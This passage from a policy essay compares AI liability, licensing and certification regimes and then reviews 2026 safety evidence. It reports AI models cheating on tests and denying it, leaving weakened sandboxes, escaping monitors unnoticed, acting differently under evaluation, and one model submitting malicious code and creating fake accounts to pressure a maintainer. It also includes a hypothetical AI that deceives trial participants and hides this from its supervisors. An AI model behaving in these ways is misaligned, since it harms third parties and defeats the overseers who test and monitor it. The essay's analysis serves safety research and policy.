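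An offence that depends on harm also makes punishment partly a matter of luck. If two developers neglect the same safeguard and only one of their models does damage, the other developer never has to explain itself. A licensing office could refuse to approve both models before release.

### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that four things determine whether a society should prefer regulation or liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He was writing about civil claims for damages, but most of his reasoning also applies to criminal fines.

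Liability has an advantage over prior approval when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, and frontier developers do know their models better than any official. A regulator who cannot tell one company's risks from another's has to set a single standard, which will be too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the dangerous ones. A company that expects to pay for harm will adjust its precautions to its own risks.

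Shavell's formal model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), also covers the case in which the regulator knows something that companies don't. Companies that underestimate a danger will take too little care, even if they could pay for all the harm it might cause. An AI regulator might know more than individual developers if it saw incident reports from all of them, or classified research on weapons.

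In the model, what a company knows is fixed. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability changes what developers try to find out. Society relies on developers to investigate and disclose new risks, he says, but the threat of lawsuits discourages them from doing so. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse, and that officials or neutral experts need power to make sure developers investigate before harm occurs.

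The procedures defence reduces this problem, because a company that never looked for dangers would struggle to prove that its precautions were reasonable. But companies would still have a reason to stop looking once they had done as much as a court was likely to expect.

Whether a developer could escape a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Shavell's examples of harms that go unpunished are hard to trace, take years to appear or are spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. A break-in by AI agents may leave detailed records, as the attack on Hugging Face did. If a model gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice, perhaps nobody will notice. A prosecutor can act even if a victim prefers not to sue, but only if someone has discovered the harm.

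When developers escape liability for some of the harm they cause, courts can partly make up for it by increasing damages in the other cases. Under the rule in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), if a company is held liable for only a fraction *q* of the harm it causes, damages should be 1/*q* times the harm. A developer held liable one time in four should therefore pay four times the harm, which works only if it has the money.

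Liability seems cheaper to administer than prior approval because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while a licensing office examines every applicant. But individual lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system's costs equal or exceed the amount victims receive. An AI licensing office would have few applications to review because only a few companies build frontier models, though each application might be enormous. Administrative cost matters less than the other factors when the possible harm is very large.

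### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Ability to pay makes the biggest difference in the worst cases. In Shavell's model, a company that faces liability chooses its precautions to minimise this sum:

cost of precautions + (chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

The last term is smaller than the real harm whenever the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose an AI developer is worth $100 billion, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that its model causes $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $500 million a year would remove the risk. Assume that victims would certainly sue and win.

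| | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion | $500 million |
| The developer | 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million | $500 million |

The precaution saves society $500 million a year but leaves the developer $400 million a year worse off. It would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $500 billion to lose. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point, that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm grows.

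A criminal fine does not solve this, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. Shavell lists criminal liability among the possible responses to insolvency, along with minimum asset requirements and safety regulation, but it helps most when managers can go to prison. The offence Slabe proposes would apply only to the company. He helped introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia under which company officers face up to 25 years in prison, and a similar penalty in AI law would still apply to officers if the company went bankrupt.

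A procedures defence does have one advantage here over strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $80 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it would cut the developer's expected bill from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer would not buy it. If a court would accept the safeguard as reasonable, buying it would remove the whole $100 million. The developer would then buy it, and society would gain $420 million a year.

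The defence would not make the $500 million precaution worth taking, though, because a developer that skipped it would still expect to lose only $100 million a year. A licensing rule could require the precaution whatever the developer's assets, provided that officials knew it existed and worked.

The calculations assume that managers decide only by comparing costs. Some would do more to prevent harm than this predicts, because they care about the victims or want the company to survive, while others would do less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists competition for market share and overconfident founders among the pressures that lead AI companies to take too little care, and notes that the prospect of a government bailout can also limit what a company expects to lose.

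### Using both tools

Shavell did not conclude that society must choose. He illustrated his model with companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator who knew only that range, and had no help from the courts, should make every company spend $86.12 on precautions. The best combination with liability depends on how well liability works:

| Company's assets | Chance of being sued after harm | Better tool if used alone | Best compulsory spending if used together |
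|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, using both regulation and liability is better than using either alone. The regulator can relax its standard because the more dangerous companies will exceed it to avoid damages. In the bottom row, liability is so weak that no company does more than the regulator requires, so adding liability to regulation gains nothing.

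Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar result by studying a different problem. They modelled negligence, the ordinary civil rule under which a company pays only if it was careless. They assumed that companies can pay and that victims will sue, but that nobody can predict how much care a court will demand. In their model, a company chooses its precautions to minimise the sum of two amounts: the cost of the precautions, and the expected harm multiplied by the chance that a court finds the precautions inadequate.

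If a company can predict fairly well how much care a court will require, a little extra spending on safety greatly improves its chance of winning, and it may spend more than is useful. If the court's standard is very hard to predict, extra spending hardly affects the verdict, so the company spends too little. A compulsory minimum corrects underspending but makes overspending worse. The best minimum is normally below the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes companies above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that this argument needs one further, mild assumption.

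An earlier version, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that companies could not guess the required standard. Frontier AI developers are in the same position now, so they could easily persuade themselves that another safeguard would not change the verdict.

For harms a developer can pay for, both models therefore support a modest compulsory minimum, with liability encouraging companies to go further. For catastrophes, the regulator has to require the full amount of care itself, because a developer that would be bankrupt either way is like the companies in the bottom row of the table.

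### Weil's answer to the insolvency problem

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks civil liability can do more than this. His paper *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes strict liability for harm done by frontier AI, plus extra damages when a small accident shows that a catastrophe could have happened. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still has money.

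He gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

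The same idea can correct the incentives of the developer worth $100 billion. Its model imposes an expected loss of $1 billion a year on society. If an accident revealed that risk once every five years, an award of $5 billion each time would cost the developer $1 billion a year on average. It could pay that, and the $500 million precaution would become worth buying if it prevented those accidents as well as the catastrophe. The award has to rise as such accidents become rarer. In Weil's example, $2 billion is enough only if every use of such a system leads to a lawsuit.

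Another advantage of strict liability is that a court does not have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Weil argues that a negligence rule encourages companies to adopt only established safeguards, while a company that pays for all harm has a reason to invent better ones. Shavell argues that careful companies under a negligence rule do too much of a risky activity, because they do not pay for the accidents that care fails to prevent. A developer with a procedures defence would have the same incentive to run more agents than it should.

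American law would make the punitive damages hard to award. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's drug trial award is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could reform the recklessness requirement, but the constitutional limit would be harder to change.

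Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate with less evidence, before seeing how the system fails. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a jury could ask how likely agents with the same poor safeguards were to have broken into a hospital instead. Records of the attack would help, but honest experts might still disagree by a factor of 100, and the award would vary by the same factor.

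The proposal fails if a catastrophe comes without a warning. It could also encourage developers to prevent only the small accidents that would serve as warnings. A contributor to the online discussion *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes this danger and suggests basing the award on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. Weil also accepts that liability cannot cover some harms. For example, if one company publishes a model and a rival then rushes out a dangerous one to keep up, no court would make the first company pay.

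Ramakrishnan prefers negligence liability because it takes more account of the benefits AI brings to people who do not pay for it, but he would make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaved much as a human criminal would, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, and the developer could still argue that it had been careful.

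The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would remove more defences than Weil proposes but do less about insolvency. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined to include 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they had followed industry practice or that the model had acted unexpectedly. But the bill does not require insurance or provide extra damages for near misses. It would therefore work well for a $5 billion disaster but badly for a $1 trillion one, which the developer might be unable to pay for.

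Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer or its investors to back it. Weil calls the idea a bit of a hybrid because the insurer would in effect issue a private licence. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues for compulsory cover limited to catastrophic risks, ideally from a specialist insurer that the main developers own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that covers only its parent company.

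Insurers have a financial reason to inspect the developer's work, but no policy is likely to pay $1 trillion. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raised their insurance costs by more than the extra safety was worth.

### What a licence does to later lawsuits and prosecutions

A legislature that adopts both prior approval and liability must decide whether official approval protects a company in court. It generally does not. Shavell noted in 1983 that a company that satisfies its regulator can still be liable, and American courts treat most safety standards as a minimum. Congress has made exceptions, and two Supreme Court cases show that this protection depends heavily on the wording of the statute.

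In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was opening a patient's blocked artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its strictest review for devices. The device statute forbids states to change or add to the federal requirements, and the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit over the design or label would do so. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules. The Court had earlier let a claim proceed in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, where the FDA had only compared the device with an older one.

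In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a drug manufacturer even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea medicine in a way that let it reach an artery. A jury awarded her $7.4 million because the label had not warned strongly enough against that method. Wyeth cited the FDA's approval in its defence, but the Court held that Congress had not barred such claims for prescription drugs and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The Court also observed that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially as new risks emerge after approval.

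That reasoning fits AI better than *Riegel* does. A developer keeps learning about its model after release, and can usually add a safeguard or withdraw access much faster than a regulator could order it to. If a licence ended its liability, it would have less reason to act on what it learned. The contrast between *Riegel* and *Lohr* also suggests that legal protection should depend on how thorough the review was, so a developer that had only filed a safety report should get none.

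Nuclear law caps what plant owners pay for an accident but does not bar victims' claims. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. Above that total, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress decides what further help to give. In a serious accident, victims do not have to prove fault.

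The shared layer gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' standards, but the limit weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. With a $16 billion limit, the AI developer facing a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe would expect to pay $16 million a year instead of $100 million. Weil therefore rejects the arrangement as a model for AI. He argues that officials can rely less on liability for nuclear plants because they know how to make the plants safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

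Licensed nuclear operators in Britain can still be prosecuted. In 2005 staff at Sellafield discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved nuclear fuel into a sealed concrete chamber for months. The leak injured nobody and nothing escaped from the building, but the operator pleaded guilty to breaching its licence and a court fined it £500,000. In 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 for poor cybersecurity, although the regulator had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

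The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also applies to these sites. Under the Act, an employer is guilty if it exposes people to a risk that it could reasonably have reduced. The employer must prove its defence, as under a failure-to-prevent offence, but the prosecutor does not have to wait for an injury. A similar law for AI would cover near misses that fall below the threshold of harm in Slabe's offence.

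### Three ways to treat a licence in court

Suppose a developer gets a licence in January after tests show that its agents stay within their limits. In March its staff see agents exchanging messages on a forbidden channel, but the staff do nothing. In May the agents break into a hospital's computers and patients die. Prosecutors charge the developer with an offence like Slabe's.

If the licence is a complete defence, the developer is acquitted. It gets a certainty that no procedures defence can offer, which gives other developers a strong reason to apply for licences. But the court ignores the warning in March, and the licence protects the developer even if the regulator made a mistake in January. Developers would therefore gain even more than usual from influencing the regulator. Legislators could limit the defence to developers that obeyed every condition and promptly reported new dangers,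 but the court would then have to examine the developer's conduct.

If the licence is no defence at all, the court considers the developer's precautions afresh. This keeps the regulator's mistakes from deciding the case, but it could be unfair, because the safeguard that failed might be one the regulator had ordered the developer to use in place of another. Developers would also have little reason to tell the regulator more than they had to for a licence, since prosecutors might use the extra information against them.

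The third possibility is to treat the licence as evidence of reasonable precautions. The jury would give the developer credit for passing the January tests and then ask why it ignored the warning in March. The regulator's written reasons would give the jury part of the benchmark that jurors in the Skansen bribery trial lacked. The licence would carry the most weight where officials had studied the risk that led to the harm, and none where the developer had hidden that risk from them.

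Evidence of this kind could also come from voluntary certificates instead of a compulsory licence. Hansen, in the technology publication MeriTalk, reports a proposal for such certificates, which would help developers show in negligence cases that they had met a standard of care. Companies might choose the least demanding certifier, so a court should look at how the certifier reached its decision before giving the certificate much weight.

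Some proposals are more generous to developers. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives: immunity for developers that accept outside audits and disclose what they find, and funds that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. Immunity could address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages investigation, but it would remove the incentive to act on the results. Protecting only the disclosure, while leaving developers liable for ignoring the dangers they disclose, would preserve more of that incentive.

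### Scherer's certification scheme

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed making the kind of liability depend on whether an AI system had been certified. A new agency would test systems and certify those it found safe, but could not ban the others. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The developer of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, as would the companies that sold or operated it, each for the full damages.

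An applicant would have to hand over its source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. It could limit certification to certain settings or require certain safeguards. If somebody modified a certified system, a court would decide at what point it departed from the approved version, and everyone responsible from that point on would face strict liability. If a negligence claim over a certified design succeeded, the agency would have to publish a report, much as investigators do after an air crash.

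This scheme falls between a complete defence and none. Certification would give a developer a real benefit, but the developer could still lose in court if it had been careless. A small company could skip an expensive review and accept the risk, so the scheme would not keep useful products off the market, as a ban might. Certification would also give courts information about a system, which they would otherwise have to get from rival experts after an accident.

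Scherer would exempt testing from strict liability if developers followed the agency's rules for a closed environment. Those rules might forbid tests on networked computers or on systems above a set level of computing power. OpenAI's tests might not have qualified, since its agents reached the internet and frontier models use enormous computing power. If they hadn't, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face compensation whether or not its precautions had been reasonable.

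Insolvency is the main weakness. For the developer worth $100 billion, remaining uncertified would cost an expected $100 million a year in damages. If the agency demanded the $500 million precaution before certifying the model, the developer would do better financially to stay uncertified. Making sellers and operators liable too would help if some of them were much richer than the developer, because they could refuse to handle an uncertified model. The Future of Life Institute's bill loses this advantage because it exempts independent cloud providers and companies that merely deploy a model.

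Scherer also proposed a public fund to pay victims of certified systems when everyone responsible was insolvent. The fund would not cover victims of uncertified systems, which nobody had checked. He acknowledged that if AI threatened catastrophe, a stricter regime like drug approval might be necessary. When a developer could never pay for the harm it risks causing, a regulator needs the power to refuse permission, because the developer can rationally accept any liability that bankruptcy will cancel.

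## Whether current evidence about AI models could meet these standards

In late 2026, a frontier developer seeking a regulator's permission to release a model can offer tests of its capabilities and behaviour, reports from monitoring it at work, studies of its internal activity, and records of past use. Some developers now combine these in something close to a safety case, the kind of argument British nuclear operators have to make.

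### Inability, control and trustworthiness

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain how a developer could argue that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and then argues that each one is unlikely. Suppose an AI agent runs a company's payroll and the developer must show that it is unlikely to steal the wages. The developer can argue inability (the agent doesn't know how to move the money), control (the bank would block the transfer) or trustworthiness (the agent could steal the money but would not try).

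The inability argument is the easiest of these to test, but it fails once models become capable enough. For much more powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth type, deference, in which people rely on AI advisers that have proved credible. Anthropic took a small step in that direction in August 2026, when it included a review by its own model, Claude, in its risk report.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases often inform licensing decisions, and that a case for a frontier model will often have to cover many users doing open-ended things. It also records the criticism that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had both problems.

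In 2025 researchers tried all three main types of argument. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models could reason their way around oversight. They found no worrying level of this ability and showed how a developer could build an inability argument on such results.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak and colleagues from Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines a control argument. A red team, which plays the attacker, adapts a model to smuggle data out of a company, and the developer measures how often its safeguards fail. The argument holds only if the red team brought out the model's full ability to smuggle data and the safeguards work as well in daily use as in the test.

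Buhl and three colleagues at AISI considered how to establish the trustworthiness of a model trained through debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers (*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*). The developer would have to show that success in debate correlates with honesty, and that the model would not become much less honest after deployment. Buhl and colleagues left both questions to future research.

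Anthropic's August 2026 report uses all three types. It claims that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely, that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. It rates the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if severe misalignment were present after all.

The "very unlikely" claim combines four weaker claims, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question and tests of their alignment. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each had a 20% chance of missing the problem and they failed independently, all four would miss it about once in 600 times. But a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could make several of them fail at once, so the failures may not be independent.

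Outsiders have had limited means to check Anthropic's argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed it on METR's behalf using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions. By contrast, a British nuclear inspector can demand the underlying evidence and withhold consent until it arrives.

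### What the tests and records support

A capability test can show that a model is able to do something, but it is weaker evidence that a model can't, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have held back. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability already fails for hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

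Part of the argument still holds in biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the next version could not replace those experts either, but objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have shown that it could. An official could find the results of one exercise with expert teams either reassuring or worrying. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

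Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must rely on control. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards. Safeguards have improved across the industry. The UK government reports that AISI's testers once found a universal jailbreak in minutes but needed several hours for a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested, so this evidence supports the claim that safeguards delay attackers, but not that they stop them.

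Behavioural tests have produced plenty of evidence against models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, so a developer can't rely on a model's own account of its conduct.

A worse case came from AISI's own tests that month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate in that setting could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept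 it. But AISI (2026) found that nobody was harmed.

Anthropic has since had a more encouraging result with sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to confine an agent. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Because the weakened sandbox left a way out, the test measured the models' inclination to leave more than their skill at escaping. The improvement is large, but 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32, and the test did not measure how often agents encounter such weaknesses in real work.

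The tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) measured skill instead. Researchers asked models to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Because it refused to try in 64% of runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

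Anthropic's newest model therefore seems less inclined to break out than Mythos 5 was, but better at it than its predecessors when asked to. Its lower inclination strengthens the case for trusting it, but its greater ability weakens the case for relying on monitors. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are also becoming less effective. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. 凤凰网 adds that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood.

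Interpretability tools can help investigators find something they already know how to look for, such as a sign that the model thinks it is being deceived. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because investigators would also find nothing if the model had a plan that the tools could not detect.

Records of use offer far larger samples. When Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5.1, monitors found it working around safety checks, or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses they examined (Anthropic). The actions served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own. A rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million responses, and the number of cases the monitors missed is unknown.

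A search for incidents can easily miss some, as Anthropic found. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered somebody else's systems. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as severe.

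Four cases in 481 million transcripts is fewer than one in 100 million, whereas Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five in AISI's tests. The rates probably differ mostly because few of the transcripts gave a model both internet access and a target. Anthropic argues that such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where extra safeguards apply and nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but a regulator would need to know how often customers create similar conditions.

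### Three million clean runs

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its model causes serious harm in fewer than one run in a million. By the rule of three, it needs about three million representative runs without a failure, which a large developer could manage. But if customers ran the model a billion times, a failure rate just within the limit could still produce about 1,000 failures.

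The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. AISI reported on 2 December that in one of its pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used interpretability tools to read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how clearly the readings linked awareness of a test to something the model did. The link was clear in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, a few models earlier. But cheema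 points out that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

An official could allow for this by counting only the runs in which awareness cannot have improved the model's conduct. The table applies the two percentages to three million clean runs, although they come from different tests:

| Runs the official sets aside | Runs left | Highest rate compatible with no failures | Possible failures in a billion runs |
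|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 43%, where awareness shaped a choice | 1.71 million | 1 in 570,000 | about 1,750 |
| 96%, where the model considered a test | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 25,000 |

The last row is deliberately harsh, because a model may wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Even so, the developer could make up for the lost runs by running 25 times as many tests. The harder problem is that the remaining runs may be unusual and provide little evidence about everyday use.

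Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of AISI's July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks the scenario is simulated.

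More realistic tests would reduce evaluation awareness, but they are more dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has, and some used it against strangers. AISI then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing about two months later, including monitoring while tests run and tighter limits on internet access. Those limits may make it easier for a model to guess that it is in a test.

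The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before release remain necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It proposes relying more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

### The evidence under the four regimes

Drug law would probably keep Mythos 5.2 off the market as a general assistant. The FDA must refuse approval when it has too little information to judge whether a product is safe for its stated use, and nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. AI tests also have a weakness that drug trials don't, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

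An application for a narrower use would have a better chance. Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted organisations for security and biomedical work. This is a little like thalidomide, which American doctors can prescribe only within a controlled programme. There is also some evidence of benefit. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding flaws. The FDA would want a controlled comparison instead of a customer's testimonial, but a developer could run one.

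Device law might be easier to satisfy, because the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can deal with harms whose probability nobody can estimate. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is the kind of reduction the EU rule requires. A notified body might still ask why Anthropic had released Mythos 5 without achieving it, and Anthropic could answer that it did not yet know how.

The notified body would have more trouble with the requirement to set criteria beforehand. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low" in June, then raised its assessment to "low" after the summer's incidents. A device manufacturer must likewise revise an estimate that proves wrong. But Mowshowitz thinks such ratings are ultimately based on impressions. A reviewer would also want to know which rating would have stopped a release.

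Nuclear regulators would ask how often the worst accident could happen. An analyst drawing an event tree would start with how many times a year an agent finds a way out of its limits, which nobody has measured. The next two branches might use the results for Mythos 5.2: a 3.1% chance that the model uses the way out and a 45% chance that the monitor misses it. Their product is 1.4%, or about one in 72. This figure is barely usable because the two results come from different sandboxes, and the model acted on its own initiative in one test and on request in the other.

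Without the first number, an American official could not make a credible estimate of the risk, and a British one could not place it in any of the three bands. Adequate protection also depends on independent safeguards, but AISI says developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another. At Sizewell B, the designers backed up complex software with simple electronics. An AI developer could do something similar by physically disconnecting a test from the internet, which works however capable the model is. That might be enough for a small closed test, but current evidence would not meet the nuclear standard for an agent with wide access to critical systems.

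Registration under a law like REACH would be simpler. The system card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and reports tests of hacking, biology, honesty and much else. A developer that reports this much could fill in any reasonable list of required results, and it would pass even if some results were alarming. The office would also face the problem German reviewers had with chemical files, since cheema could not tell from Anthropic's wording how common evaluation awareness was in its audit.

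### The search for formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a method for proving that an AI system is safe, rather than inferring it from tests. The method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

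For software that controls an infusion pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how the drug builds up in a patient's blood, and the specification would set a maximum concentration. The verifier would try to prove that no permitted sequence of readings could lead the software to exceed that maximum. Such a proof covers every case, so it doesn't require three million test runs, and it holds even if the software can recognise a test. But if the equations are wrong for patients with kidney disease, the software could give them a toxic dose even though the proof is valid.

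Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of human bodies or societies precise enough to prove that an AI system will not harm them. Safety requirements are also hard to specify, since "do not help anyone to build a weapon" has no agreed mathematical form. Supporters of such proofs reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that a guarantee for a narrow system, such as one that balances a power grid, would already be useful. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas.

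Proofs have become much easier to write since 2024. Researchers once spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating-system core of roughly 9,000 lines of code. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had produced a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A developer might now be able to verify far more of the software that surrounds a model, including the sandbox. That would help against escapes like those in July, when OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

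Proofs about the models themselves are much further behind. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for tiny models that only had to pick the largest of a few numbers. They found that shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the model worked. A short proof for a frontier model would require a nearly complete explanation of how it works. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted their focus away from seeking such an explanation.

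Making proofs easier to produce also would not supply the missing world model, even for a sandbox. In all four incidents Anthropic found in its own transcripts, a configuration mistake had connected the test to the internet. A proof about the sandbox's code would have ruled out that mistake only if it also covered the network settings.

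## What a licence application for a frontier model would have to contain

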